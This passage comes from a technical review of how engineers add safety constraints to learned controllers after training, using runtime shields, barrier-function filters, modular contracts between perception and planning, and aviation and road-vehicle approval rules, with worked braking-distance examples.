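In 150 simulated trials of taking a cube from a shelf, with obstacles added after training, the controller alone succeeded without a collision in 3.3%. Moving each action once to the nearest safe one raised this to 55.3%, and CS-Pi raised it to 81.3%. On a real arm, the controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, moving each action once in 8, and CS-Pi in 11. The difference between 8 and 11 could easily be due to chance.

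Two of the method's limits also matter for cars. On the real arm, the program estimated the obstacles' positions from a camera only once per run, so it would not track an obstacle that moved during the run. The method also checks only as far as the end of the next short movement. A movement can be safe in itself and still end in the losing set, as coasting from 55 metres does on the wet road.

### Simplex: a switch and a verified backup

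A shield, or safety filter, checks each action before the car carries it out, without changing the controller. The Simplex architecture, which *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes and extends, does this with a switch and a backup controller that is simple enough to verify. The backup's recoverable region contains the states from which it is guaranteed to keep the system safe. At each step, the switch predicts the state that the proposed action will lead to and hands control to the backup if that state is outside the region.

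For the wet road, the backup could brake fully. Its recoverable region is then every state with a gap of at least v²/8. If the network proposes coasting at 62 metres, the next gap will be 52 metres and the switch allows it. If it proposes coasting at 58 metres, the next gap would be 48 metres, so the backup brakes instead. To adapt the dry-road shield, the engineer changes b from 8 to 4 and rechecks the proof for the backup, but leaves the network unchanged, whatever its size.

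In the original design, the backup stays in control once it takes over, so one risky proposal can end the mission. Phan and colleagues add a rule for switching back. Their simulated rover moves at up to 0.8 metres per second and must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. At full speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres, and it returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. With the same threshold for taking over and returning control, control could switch back and forth at every step.

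They also retrain the network while the backup is in control. The network keeps proposing actions, a simulator works out where each would have led, and training penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. (The repair method of Zhou and colleagues also learns from a safety controller's interventions.) The backup had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave about 71,000 training updates. In tests without the shield from 1,000 starting points, retraining cut the number of runs with an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training produced a smaller improvement.

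### Filters that correct an action instead of replacing it

A switch does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A filter based on a barrier function, the kind of function that certified a safe set earlier, acts sooner and more gently. For the wet road, let

h = gap − v²/8,

the number of metres to spare. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

h(next) ≥ (1 − β) × h(now).

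With β = 0.2, the car may use up at most a fifth of its margin in each step. At a gap of 80 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the margin is 30 metres, so at least 24 metres must remain after half a second. Coasting would leave 20. The filter solves the inequality for the smallest sufficient change to the proposed action, which is braking at about 1.6 metres per second squared. At this speed, the Simplex switch would not have acted until the gap was below 60 metres. The drawback is that the filter overrides the network more often, because it forbids coasting at any gap below 100 metres.

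*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) applies this inequality to a simulated drone that flies through narrow mazes. At each step the permitted accelerations form an ellipse, and the filter moves the network's proposed acceleration to a point in the ellipse close to the nearest permitted one. The filter uses a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it and the network together need only about 36 kilobytes of storage on a small chip. Before training, the drone hit a wall on every flight without the filter and on none with it, but none of the filtered flights reached the goal.

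If the constraint is hard to write as a formula, the filter can be a trained network that takes the constraint as an input. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user uses an image to specify what to avoid. Its filter had safe rates comparable to those of a filter trained for one fixed constraint. The engineer has to test a learned filter like any other network.

A filter on the brakes can also keep the car from reaching the speed its planner requests, and the planner may rely on the car reaching that speed. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the limit to the target instead. In a car, this would mean lowering the target speed before it reaches the speed controller, which would then work exactly as its designers verified it. The paper tests the method on a simulated battery system, not a vehicle.

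### Short verified programs as shields

For many systems, a backup controller and its recoverable region are harder to write down than for a braking car. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) generates both automatically. The method searches for a short program that roughly imitates the network, then for a barrier function that proves the program keeps the system safe. For balancing a pendulum, one such program sets the force to −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. While the system runs, the shield predicts the next state under the network's action. If that state is outside the proved region, the program acts instead.

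This makes it possible to add a constraint after training. Zhu and colleagues trained a network to keep the pendulum's angle within 90 degrees and then tightened the limit to 30, with a similar limit on its angular velocity. The network broke the new limits 41 times in 1,000 simulated runs. With a new shield it never did, and the shield overrode only 414 of 5 million decisions. They also changed the physics or the surroundings of larger networks:

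| Change after training | Failures in 1,000 runs without a new shield | Time to build the shield | Overrides in 5 million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
| Pendulum, 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum, 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| Car with a new obstacle to avoid | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

Training one of these networks took at least 1,500 seconds, so building a new shield was much quicker. But in three of the 15 main benchmarks, which used smaller networks, building the shield took slightly longer than training the network. The shields added 2% to 21% to the running time.

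Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, reduce this cost with an even simpler shield called Aegis. For a quadcopter it computes a safe command K, equal to −0.48 times the angle minus 1.29 times the angular velocity. If the network's command differs from K by more than 0.59, the shield uses K. Averages over eight simulated systems were:

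| | Zhu and colleagues' method | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Time to build the shield | 337 s | 112 s |
| Overrides in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |

Neither shield allowed a violation in 1,000 runs of each system, but the evidence for their safety differs. Zhu and colleagues' shield checks that the next state is in a region they have proved safe. Shi and colleagues prove that K is safe, but they tune the threshold of 0.59 in simulation. A command that differs from K's by 0.5 is below the threshold and may be safe, but the proof does not cover it.

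Shielding also made the systems slower to settle. The networks took 13.3 steps on average alone and 23.6 with Aegis. The simple backup controller alone took 25.1, so shielding removed most of the networks' speed advantage over it.

### How shields go wrong

A shield, like a closed-loop proof, depends on its model of the physics. If the engineer forgets to change b from 8 to 4, the shield allows the network to coast until the gap is below 35 metres, and the car crashes just as it would have without a shield. The shield's checks don't reveal the mistake, because every state it approved was recoverable under its model. Findeisen and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers only motion without disturbances. When they added gusts of wind, some drones left their safe region even though the filter had approved every acceleration.

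If the engineer always assumed a wet road, the car would brake from 60 metres even on dry days. As a compromise, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) proposes narrowing the permitted actions when conditions seem likely to change faster than the controller can adapt. This does not guarantee safety under every possible change.

Sometimes a controller has no safe action left. Zhu and colleagues' programs end with the instruction "abort" for states outside every region they have proved safe. Aborting may be acceptable on a test bench, but a car 40 metres behind a slower one on a road that has suddenly become wet still needs a command. The designer has to choose that command in advance, and full braking at least reduces the speed of the impact.

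Switching between a learned controller's actions and safe replacements can cause abrupt changes in control. In a simulated platoon of eight cars, Zhu and colleagues' network often output another unsafe action immediately after a correction, so the shield had to intervene several times in a row. It intervened 1,080 times in total, although the network alone had failed in only 40 runs. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) blends the safe action in gradually to avoid abrupt changes. Its results still depend on the quality of the safe action, and moving obstacles may require further changes to the filter.

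A controller can also come to depend on its shield. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum while a backup replaced every unrecoverable action, and used the replacement as the training example. Without the backup, these networks produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, typically after about 15 steps. Their training had never included the results of their own unrecoverable actions. When training penalised the network's own proposal instead, none of the 1,000 runs failed.

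The drone shows the same effect more weakly. With the smallest training set, the network trained with its filter reached the goal in 102 of 108 flights and never hit a wall. With the filter switched off, it reached the goal in 78 flights and hit a wall in 6, all at the same bend and all from one of the three training runs. When the filter was added only after training, some drones came to a standstill because the network kept outputting the same command and the filter kept reducing it to zero. Only 60 flights reached the goal. With more training data, however, adding the filter afterwards worked better than training with it, so an engineer has to try both. She should also test the controller in simulation with the filter off to find out how much it depends on the filter.

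Two constraints can conflict. Suppose the wet-road rule requires braking at 4 metres per second squared from 50 metres, while a lorry close behind makes braking above 2 dangerous. No action satisfies both. Some filters handle this by permitting a limit to be exceeded with a penalty, but then the limit is no longer guaranteed. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one such method still broke a height limit on a hopping robot. Bhattacharya and colleagues apply constraints one after another, and the last takes priority, so the engineer has to decide which constraint matters most.

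A constraint can also conflict with the task. When Huang and colleagues narrowed a robot arm's joint limits by 30%, the arm stayed within the new limits but stacked fewer blocks, because it needed some of the movements they ruled out. In the lorry example, the car can satisfy both rules if the shield accounts for both from the start. With braking limited to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to brake, so it has to start by 110 metres.

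## Dividing the controller into modules so that a change stays local

A shield leaves the network alone and puts the new constraint in a separate component. Modularity extends this idea to the whole controller, so that an engineer can replace the part at fault and keep the evidence for the rest. The argument for it has three premises:

- Each module has a fixed interface, and the rest of the controller depends only on what passes through it.
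- An engineer can understand and check each module alone.
- A change inside a module cannot spread past its interface.

In a closed loop, changing one module also changes the inputs to others, because its effects spread through the physical world. If a new braking module lets the car get closer to the one ahead, the unchanged perception module receives images of closer cars. An engineer can at most hope to show that these effects do no harm, and for that she needs to know what each module guarantees to the others.

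### Modules in a hand-designed controller

The clearest proof is about controllers that choose among ready-made actions. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2022) represents such a controller as a decision structure, a diagram of nodes and arrows. Each node holds an action or a check, which returns a value such as "success" or "failure". The controller starts at the first node and keeps following the arrow labelled with the returned value until it reaches a node with no matching arrow, then carries out the action there. It has no memory, so every decision starts again from the first node. Decision trees are decision structures, and so are the behaviour trees that programmers use to arrange the actions of robots and game characters.

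A set of nodes is a module if every arrow from outside enters at the same node, and if where the controller goes after leaving the set depends only on the returned value, not on which node returned it. A function call in an ordinary program works the same way. In decision trees and behaviour trees, the modules correspond to the subtrees. A fast algorithm finds all the modules in any decision structure.

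Biggar and colleagues prove that replacing a module has no wider effect than replacing a single action, in the sense that any condition sufficient to approve a new action has a counterpart sufficient to approve a new module. This holds whatever verification method the engineer uses. Under one such condition, the new module must return each value that matters to the rest of the controller in exactly the same situations as the old one, and it must guarantee everything about the world that the old one guaranteed. An engineer who has checked both doesn't need to examine the rest of the controller or know which requirement the controller was originally proved to meet.

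Their example is a solar-powered drone that must wait for a goal, fly there and take a photograph. It must never be in the air with an empty battery, and in a storm it must be on the ground or at high altitude. The researchers describe the effect of each action with a formula. For instance, after "avoid", the action for bad weather, the drone is on the ground or at high altitude. They also make assumptions about the world, such as that wind precedes every storm and that the weather eventually stays calm.

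The researchers' first design checked the weather, then the battery, then the goal. A verifier found a run in which the drone encountered wind while its battery was low, climbed in response to the wind, and ran out of battery in the air. They moved the battery check to the front, but the verifier then found that a drone with a low battery would land and never take off again, so it would never take its photograph. They added an action that makes the drone ascend, and this version passed.

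They then replaced a module of seven nodes and only had to compare the old module with the new one. The saving was modest because the module was not much smaller than the whole controller, but it would be larger in a larger system. The saving also depends on which nodes change. "Go to the goal" and "ascend" form a module of their own, so an engineer who edits both has to check only that pair. If she edits "go to the goal" and "photograph", the smallest module containing both has five nodes. In a badly arranged controller, the smallest module containing her edits may be the whole controller, and she has to verify all of it again.

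The local check did not help with the two bugs, because it shows that a new module preserves the behavior of a correct controller, and there was no correct controller until the repairs were finished. The researchers therefore verified the whole structure again after each repair. An engineer also has to verify the whole structure again when adding a requirement that the old controller did not meet. Such modules are most useful for swapping in a faster or clearer part that does the same job, and less useful for repairs and new constraints. The check can also reject a harmless change, because a new module may behave differently from the old one and still meet the requirement.

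This theorem covers how people arrange actions, not the weights in a trained network. If an action such as "go to the goal" is itself a network with a million weights, the proof holds only when that network does what its formula states, and someone has to show that separately.

### One network for each kind of track segment

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) gives such a proof for a small learned controller. It steers a simulated racing car that senses the track walls with 21 laser rays and must not touch them. The tracks are made up of straights and of left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. The researchers trained one network for 90-degree turns, which they also use on straights, and another for 120-degree turns. For left turns, they mirror the inputs and the steering. Further networks, together called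 the mode predictor, identify the current kind of segment from the laser readings and select the matching network.

For each kind of segment, a program finds an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The proof then has two parts:

- From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- Every state in an exit region lies in the entry region of the next segment, whichever kind that is.

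Together, these proofs show that the car can safely complete any track built from the five kinds of segment, including all of the nearly ten million possible sequences of ten segments. For straights, which can be any length above a minimum, the proof shows that the car keeps returning to a certain set of states as it moves forward.

Dividing the task also made training easier. Ivanov and colleagues tried training single networks on one complete track, with up to 256 neurons in each of two layers, but none safely completed a lap. The separate networks had 64 neurons per layer and handled every track. The researchers acknowledge that a larger single network or a different reward might have worked.

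The proofs need a car that drives very consistently. The entry region that the program found was 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long, and the car's heading could vary by only about a third of a degree. The researchers split a slightly larger region into 1,000 pieces for each turn, and each piece took 6 to 12 hours on average. The total for the four turns was about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on their 80-core machine if each piece used one core. The networks accounted for only about 5% of this time. Most of it went to computing the car's motion and handling laser rays that might hit either of two walls, so even smaller networks would have saved little time.

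This design does not keep changes local either. The mode predictor can mistake the approach to a sharp turn for a straight and select the wrong network, so the proof for that turn has to cover the mistake. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the check for each segment involves the full controller. An engineer who retrains the 90-degree network may therefore have to repeat the proofs for the 120-degree turns as well.

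### A contract between perception and planning

Engineers can also divide a controller by function, with one module for perception and another for decision-making. Each module then needs a contract that states what the module assumes and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold.

Take the car closing on a slower one again. Its brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared, it makes ten decisions a second, and the gap must not fall below 5 metres. To keep the example simple, suppose that the car always knows the closing speed v exactly. Two contracts are then enough:

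- **Perception** assumes a clear view of the car ahead. It guarantees that the gap it reports is within 2 metres of the true gap.
- **The planner** assumes that the reported gap is that accurate. It guarantees full braking whenever the reported gap is v²/16 + 0.1v + 5 + 2 metres or less.

At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to brake, closes 2 metres before the next decision and must keep a gap of at least 5 metres. With perfect perception, the planner could wait until the gap was 32 metres. Because the reading may be 2 metres too long, the planner must brake at a reported 34. In the worst case, perception reports just over 34 metres when the true gap is just over 32, and the car coasts. At the next decision the true gap is just over 30 metres. The reading is now at most just over 32, which is below 34, so the planner brakes and the smallest gap is just over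 5 metres.

Now the engineer wants to replace the perception network. If the new one is never wrong by more than 1 metre, it meets the old contract and she can leave the planner unchanged. Another network might be wrong by only half a metre on average but occasionally by 4 metres. It would look better in most tests, but with the old planner the gap could shrink to 3 metres. She would therefore have to change the planner too, raising its margin from 2 metres to 4.

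Contracts can also reveal that two modules are incompatible even when each works as specified. Suppose the perception contract guarantees accuracy only for gaps above 10 metres, because at closer range the car ahead fills the image, but the planner's contract allows the gap to shrink to 5 metres. An engineer can find this mismatch by comparing the two contracts, before anyone drives the car.

An interface between modules must fix what a value means as well as its format. Suppose the old network measures the gap to the rear bumper of the car ahead, and a new one measures it to the middle of that car. Both report a single number in metres, but for a car 4.5 metres long the new number is 2.25 metres too high, which is more than the whole margin. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, therefore want interfaces to specify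 units, coordinate systems, how long a value is valid and how uncertain it is, and to allow the answer "unknown". They argue that the complete system need not be verified again after a part is updated, as long as the part meets the same contracts and its outputs keep the same meaning. Their position paper sets out a research agenda, not a finished method.

### Combining proofs with tests

Nobody can prove a 2-metre limit for a camera network in all weathers, so some of the evidence has to come from tests. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts supported by proofs, simulation or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification, and records which evidence supports which conclusion.

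The main example is an emergency-braking system with the same structure as the one above. A safety filter orders full braking when the car ahead seems too close, and its threshold includes an allowance for perception error. The distance comes from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with a neural network. The camera has no accuracy guarantee, the radar's accuracy is guaranteed only if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's accuracy is guaranteed only if there is no rain or snow.

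The system uses the median of the camera, radar and laser readings. If the radar and the laser are both within 2 metres of the truth, so is the median, however wrong the camera is, because the median is either one of their two readings or a value between them. The researchers could therefore prove the perception contract for the 35% of situations in which the conditions for both the radar and the laser hold, and run all their simulations on the other 65%.

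After eight hours of simulation, the tool established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. Without the proof for the easy situations, this lower bound was 91.55%, which the version with the proof had passed within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the bounds after eight hours were 99.81% with the proof and 99.61% without it.

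The true rates may be higher than these lower bounds, but a car that might violate its requirement in 5% of runs is far from ready for the road. The braking example also uses simple simulated sensors that add errors to the true distance, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

The researchers wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. Lean, a proof-checking program, checked every step and found the proofs valid, so nobody had to trust the AI's reasoning. If this works on larger systems, the work of writing proofs will no longer be one of the main practical objections to contracts.

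### Small networks in place of a large one

A developer might try to divide a large network that is already trained. *MAGNets* (Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) first adds a narrow layer, usually of one to nine neurons, just before the large network's output. It then trains a separate network of at most 16 neurons to reproduce each number in that layer. A list of linear formulas turns these numbers into actions.

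Across 16 simulated tasks, the group of small networks had on average about 11% as many weights as the original network. Its rewards were mostly within 5% of the original's, but were 25% worse on one task, swinging up a two-part pendulum. On most tasks, the group did much better than a single network the size of one of its members, although this comparison favours the group because it has several times as many neurons.

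The small networks are easy to analyse. For a car that has to climb a hill, Dey and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 252 boxes and computed which actions the controller could take in each. This open-loop proof covers only the controller's outputs, not where the car will go.

The pieces are less useful as modules. In the hill task, four small networks each produce one number, and all four numbers appear in the formula that scores each of the three actions. Raising one of these numbers, M2, by 1 changes the three scores by −1.26, −0.65 and +1.29. The controller takes the action with the highest score, so a change to M2's network can affect every decision. Nobody knows what M2 stands for, so an engineer can check that a replacement network produces the same M2 but has no specification for what M2 should be. The groups of neurons that Soligo and colleagues found inside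 trained networks at least had recognisable functions, one for each direction of movement.

### When parts trained together depend on each other

Dividing a network into modules before training doesn't guarantee that each module will do its own job. Suppose engineers train the car's perception and planner together and reward only good driving. Perception might learn to report every gap 3 metres too short, while the planner learns to brake at a reported 29 metres. The car then brakes at a true gap of 32 metres and keeps its 5-metre margin. If an engineer later installs a perfectly accurate perception module, the car will brake at a true gap of 29 metres, and the margin could shrink to 2.

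*MeMo* (Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent a related problem in walking and grasping robots. A central network, the boss, sends signals to modules that each move the joints of one physical part, such as a leg or finger. All the legs share one set of weights. The leg module is meant to be reused on a robot with more legs, so that only the boss has to be retrained.

Dividing the controller into modules doesn't keep changes local if the high-level controller does all the work. Suppose an arm uses five motors to push a lever. Ideally, the high-level controller sends the module one number, the angle of the lever, and the module works out what the five motors must do. But if the signal can carry enough numbers, the high-level controller can learn to control each motor itself, while the module merely passes on its commands. The module is then of no use to a new high-level controller.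 Limiting the signal to one number would prevent this, but Tjandrasuwita and colleagues say it makes training very difficult.

The module receives a wide signal, with random noise added during training. The noise would obscure precise instructions for each motor, so the module has to learn how the joints move together and respond mainly to a few broad changes in the signal.

To test this, the researchers froze the modules of a six-legged robot and trained a new boss from scratch for the same robot and task. With modules trained under noise, the new boss needed at most half the training steps to match the final performance of the best alternative. Modules with the same architecture but trained without noise helped much less. Measurements of the networks suggest why. Without noise, most changes in the boss's signal affected the joints about equally strongly, while with noise only a few had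 much effect.

The trained modules also sped up learning on new robots. For a 12-legged robot and a 10-legged one with mixed parts, training was about twice as efficient as with the best competing method, and the robots performed better in the end. But the boss had to be retrained for each robot, and a new boss needs new safety evidence even if the legs do not. When the researchers moved the six-legged robot to terrain with obstacles, they retrained the modules along with the boss, so the change did not stay local. All the tests were in simulation and included no safety constraints.

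### What interfaces cost

Every interface between modules discards some information. A camera network may assign a 60% probability to a car 30 metres ahead and 40% to a shadow. If the interface allows only a gap in metres, the planner receives either "30" or "no car", and it cannot slow down slightly to allow for the uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues warn that such losses can occur at each boundary between sensing, reasoning and acting.

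Dey and colleagues varied how many numbers the small networks pass to the final formulas while keeping the size of each small network fixed, which gives some idea of the effect on performance.

| Simulated robot | Original reward | Reward with a narrow interface | With a wider one | With the widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,483 | 2,286 (4 numbers) | 3,966 (10) | 4,636 (14) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,877 | 825 (1 number) | 4,420 (2) | 4,615 (4) |
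| Hopper | 1,286 | 199 (2 numbers) | 274 (3) | 1,274 (4) |

An interface that is slightly too narrow can sharply reduce a controller's performance. The hopping robot scored 274 points when the interface carried three numbers and 1,274 when it carried four. Some of the improvement may come from the additional small network that produces each extra number, so the effect of interface width is probably smaller than the difference in the table.

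A wider interface between modules can help, but it makes them harder to check. If the planner receives only a gap and a closing speed, and the engineer divides each into ten ranges, she has 100 combinations to verify. If the perception module also sends its confidence and the object's width, each also divided into ten ranges, she has 10,000.

Failure rates also add up across modules, because the guarantee from Vin and colleagues' tool has to allow for different modules failing in different runs. If perception meets its contract in at least 95% of runs and the brakes meet theirs in at least 99%, both are guaranteed to do so in only 0.95 + 0.99 − 1 = 94% of runs. For ten modules at 99% each, the guarantee is only 90%. To guarantee that a system of ten modules fails in at most one run in a million, an engineer would need to show that each module fails in at most one in ten million, which takes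 about 30 million runs per module without a failure. Testing the complete system to the one-in-a-million standard takes about three million. Contracts therefore save effort only if the engineer can prove some of them or reuse existing evidence.

Safety margins add up in the same way. Suppose four modules can each add an error of up to 2 metres to the car's estimate of the gap. The planner has to keep 8 metres in reserve, because all four errors could point the same way. If the errors are independent, they usually partly cancel, and the typical total is only twice the typical error of one module. The car therefore brakes earlier than it needs to on almost every approach. A single network can learn from its training data how the errors combine and brake later, but it is much harder to prove that it has learned this correctly.

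But modularity can improve performance. Ivanov and colleagues' separate networks drove every track, while their single networks couldn't complete a lap. Dividing a task can make it learnable, especially when a run is long and it is hard to tell from a single reward which part went wrong.

### The dispute over automated driving

Developers of automated cars disagree about how much to divide the controller. Tesla and Wayve have favoured end-to-end networks, while Mobileye has argued for keeping separate components. Companies' safety claims do not always help an engineer choose between these designs. For example, NVIDIA (2025) claims that its Halos system, which covers training, simulation and the computer in the car, builds safety and explainability into driving software, but a company could make that claim for either design.

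In Waymo's school-bus recall, a new prediction method disrupted an older feature that relied on the predictions. Engineers can write a contract specifying what such a feature needs, in this case that the predictions do not treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way. They can then test a new prediction method against the contract on recordings of stopped buses before release. Public documents don't show whether Waymo had such a contract. An end-to-end network has no separate prediction to test this way, so its developers would have to detect the fault from how the vehicle drives.

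The test car whose planner could not receive information about cyclists lost that information at an interface between modules. A network that maps camera images directly to a path has no such interface, but it may still learn to ignore cyclists if few appeared in its training data. That flaw would be harder to discover than a missing connection.

The experiments that include both designs do not show which is safer on the road. Ivanov and colleagues compared them directly, but with a simulated racing car on an empty track. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco ran a modular and an end-to-end controller on the same small indoor car, but their aim was to measure how simulation differs from reality. A useful comparison for road cars would give both designs the same sensors, training data and routes. Even then, if one design failed in one run in 1,000 and the other in one in 2,000, testers would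 need about 47,000 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

They should also compare how easily the two designs can be changed, because this is the main advantage claimed for modules. They could give both teams the same request, such as a new rule for school buses, and rerun thousands of scenes that both cars had previously handled correctly. The number of new failures would measure modifiability directly, as would the working hours and computing time each team needed to show that the car was safe again.

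A developer can also combine the designs by letting an end-to-end network drive while a separate checker rejects dangerous plans. Interfuser, which Sahu and colleagues attacked with blurred images, has a safety controller that does this, but it makes the car drive very slowly.

How much the checker helps depends on what it shares with the network. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous plan in one run in 1,000, and the checker misses one dangerous plan in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous plan gets through in one run in a million. But if both modules rely on the same camera software, and one in ten of the network's dangerous plans happens because that software failed to detect an object, the checker will miss those plans too. A dangerous plan then gets through in about one run in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often, even though the diagram shows the network and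 checker as separate modules.

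## What evidence regulators ask for, before release and after a change

An engineer who is satisfied that her controller is safe must often also convince an authority that had no part in building it. She does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

For the car closing on a slower one, the main claim could be that the gap never falls below 5 metres on a dry road at closing speeds of up to 20 metres per second. If the car makes ten decisions a second, this follows from three smaller claims:

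- The radar never reports a gap more than 2 metres too long.
- At the highest closing speed, the controller brakes fully once the reported gap is 34 metres or less.
- The brakes deliver at least 8 metres per second squared.

The engineer could support the first claim with sensor tests, the second with a proof about the network and the third with measurements on a test track. If the brakes deliver only 7.2, the safety case fails, even though the network has not changed. She can also use the structure to see what to replace when something changes.

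*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments, to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. Developers build the argument iteratively, which suits reinforcement learning because a new reward or simulator can change everything the controller does.

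A regulator can ask for evidence about a controller's behaviour in tests, the process by which the developer trained and checked it, or the mechanism inside it. Test results cover only the runs that the testers tried, a careful process can still produce a bad controller, and few people can read the mechanism of a large network. A closed-loop proof derives a conclusion about behaviour from the mechanism, but that conclusion holds only within the proof's model of the physics.

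### Aviation: how the developer trained the network

Aviation authorities traditionally expect developers to trace each line of code back to a requirement, but nobody can trace a single weight in a neural network this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposes learning assurance, which applies similar discipline to the data and the training. The developer writes down the requirements and operating conditions, shows that the data cover those conditions, trains the network, tests it on separate data, and then tests it again in the form that will run on the aircraft's computer. If the recordings for the car-following network contained only closing speeds of 5 and 10 metres per second, an approver could object before training began.

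EASA also asks for explainability in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. It treats explanations used during development and after operation as part of AI assurance, and explanations used during operation as part of human factors. This is the closest EASA comes to asking how a network works, but it also lists the limits of human comprehension among the problems to manage, so an applicant may have to explain a network that nobody fully understands. The paper is guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval.

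EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, would turn much of this into detailed specifications. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A proposed third issue of EASA's guidance, the concept paper, already includes reinforcement learning, along with "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.

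The current proposal covers a network that learned to brake from recordings of drivers, but not one that learned by practising in a simulator, even if both brake at the same moment in every test. This is because an approver can examine a set of recordings for gaps, whereas a controller that learns by practice generates its own data, which change as it learns. A developer might try to avoid the exclusion by training a second network to copy the simulator-trained one, which is supervised learning, so the approver should ask where the training examples came from.

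The industry standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain machine learning is late. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report of June 2026 still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the responsible working group, now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

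Training involves chance, but once the developer freezes the weights, an ordinary network gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences. An approver can therefore examine one fixed controller. The working group's page describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, unlike other avionics software, which is misleading for most of the controllers discussed so far. The harder problem is that a tiny change in the input may produce a very different output.

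The US Federal Aviation Administration report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies a different approach, called Overarching Properties, to a learned system at the most demanding level of design assurance. This approach replaces prescribed development steps with an argument from the applicant that the developers defined the right behaviour, that the system shows it, and that anything else in the system does no harm. The last point is particularly hard to argue for a neural network, because it is hard to identify the parts that the intended behaviour doesn't need.

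### Road vehicles: what the whole car does

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on the road. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 was the first European framework for approving automated driving systems in this way. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how the regulation deals with systems that nobody can fully inspect. The regulation limits where and when the car may drive itself (its operational design domain). Its scenario tests evaluate the whole system's behaviour rather than the mechanisms of particular components. It also relies heavily on road tests and on monitoring after release.

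Eriksson starts from three well-known reasons why outsiders cannot understand an algorithm: its owner keeps it secret, they lack the skills, or it is too complex. He adds a fourth, that some behaviour arises only when the system interacts with an open physical environment. Publishing the weights would not solve this closed-loop problem. He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that the public have become subjects in an experiment that continues on the road.

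The criticism is fair, but some monitoring is unavoidable because no practical amount of testing before release could remove all the uncertainty. Whole-system tests also give developers little reason to build a readable or modular controller, because it gets no better result than an opaque one that drives the same way.

In December 2025, CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and carmakers, submitted *ADS* (2025), a clarification about the use of AI in automated driving systems. The UN working party has since amended and approved the related proposal for a global technical regulation, and a UN regulation may follow.

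In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authority checks them afterwards, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The federal regulator therefore became involved in Waymo's school-bus problem after release, through investigations and a recall.

### The closed file on Tesla's driver assistance

On 10 April 2026, after 18 months of tests, RDW approved Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised, Tesla's system for steering, braking and accelerating on motorways and city streets. Sterling, Roy and Meijer (2026) reported that this was the first such approval in Europe. The driver remains responsible and must watch the road, so the system counts as driver assistance and falls under different rules from a self-driving car. RDW used UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, and Article 39 of the EU's type-approval rules, which allows exemptions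 for new technology. As an example of a departure from current rules, the Finnish authority, Traficom, says the system may adapt the car's speed to the surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit.

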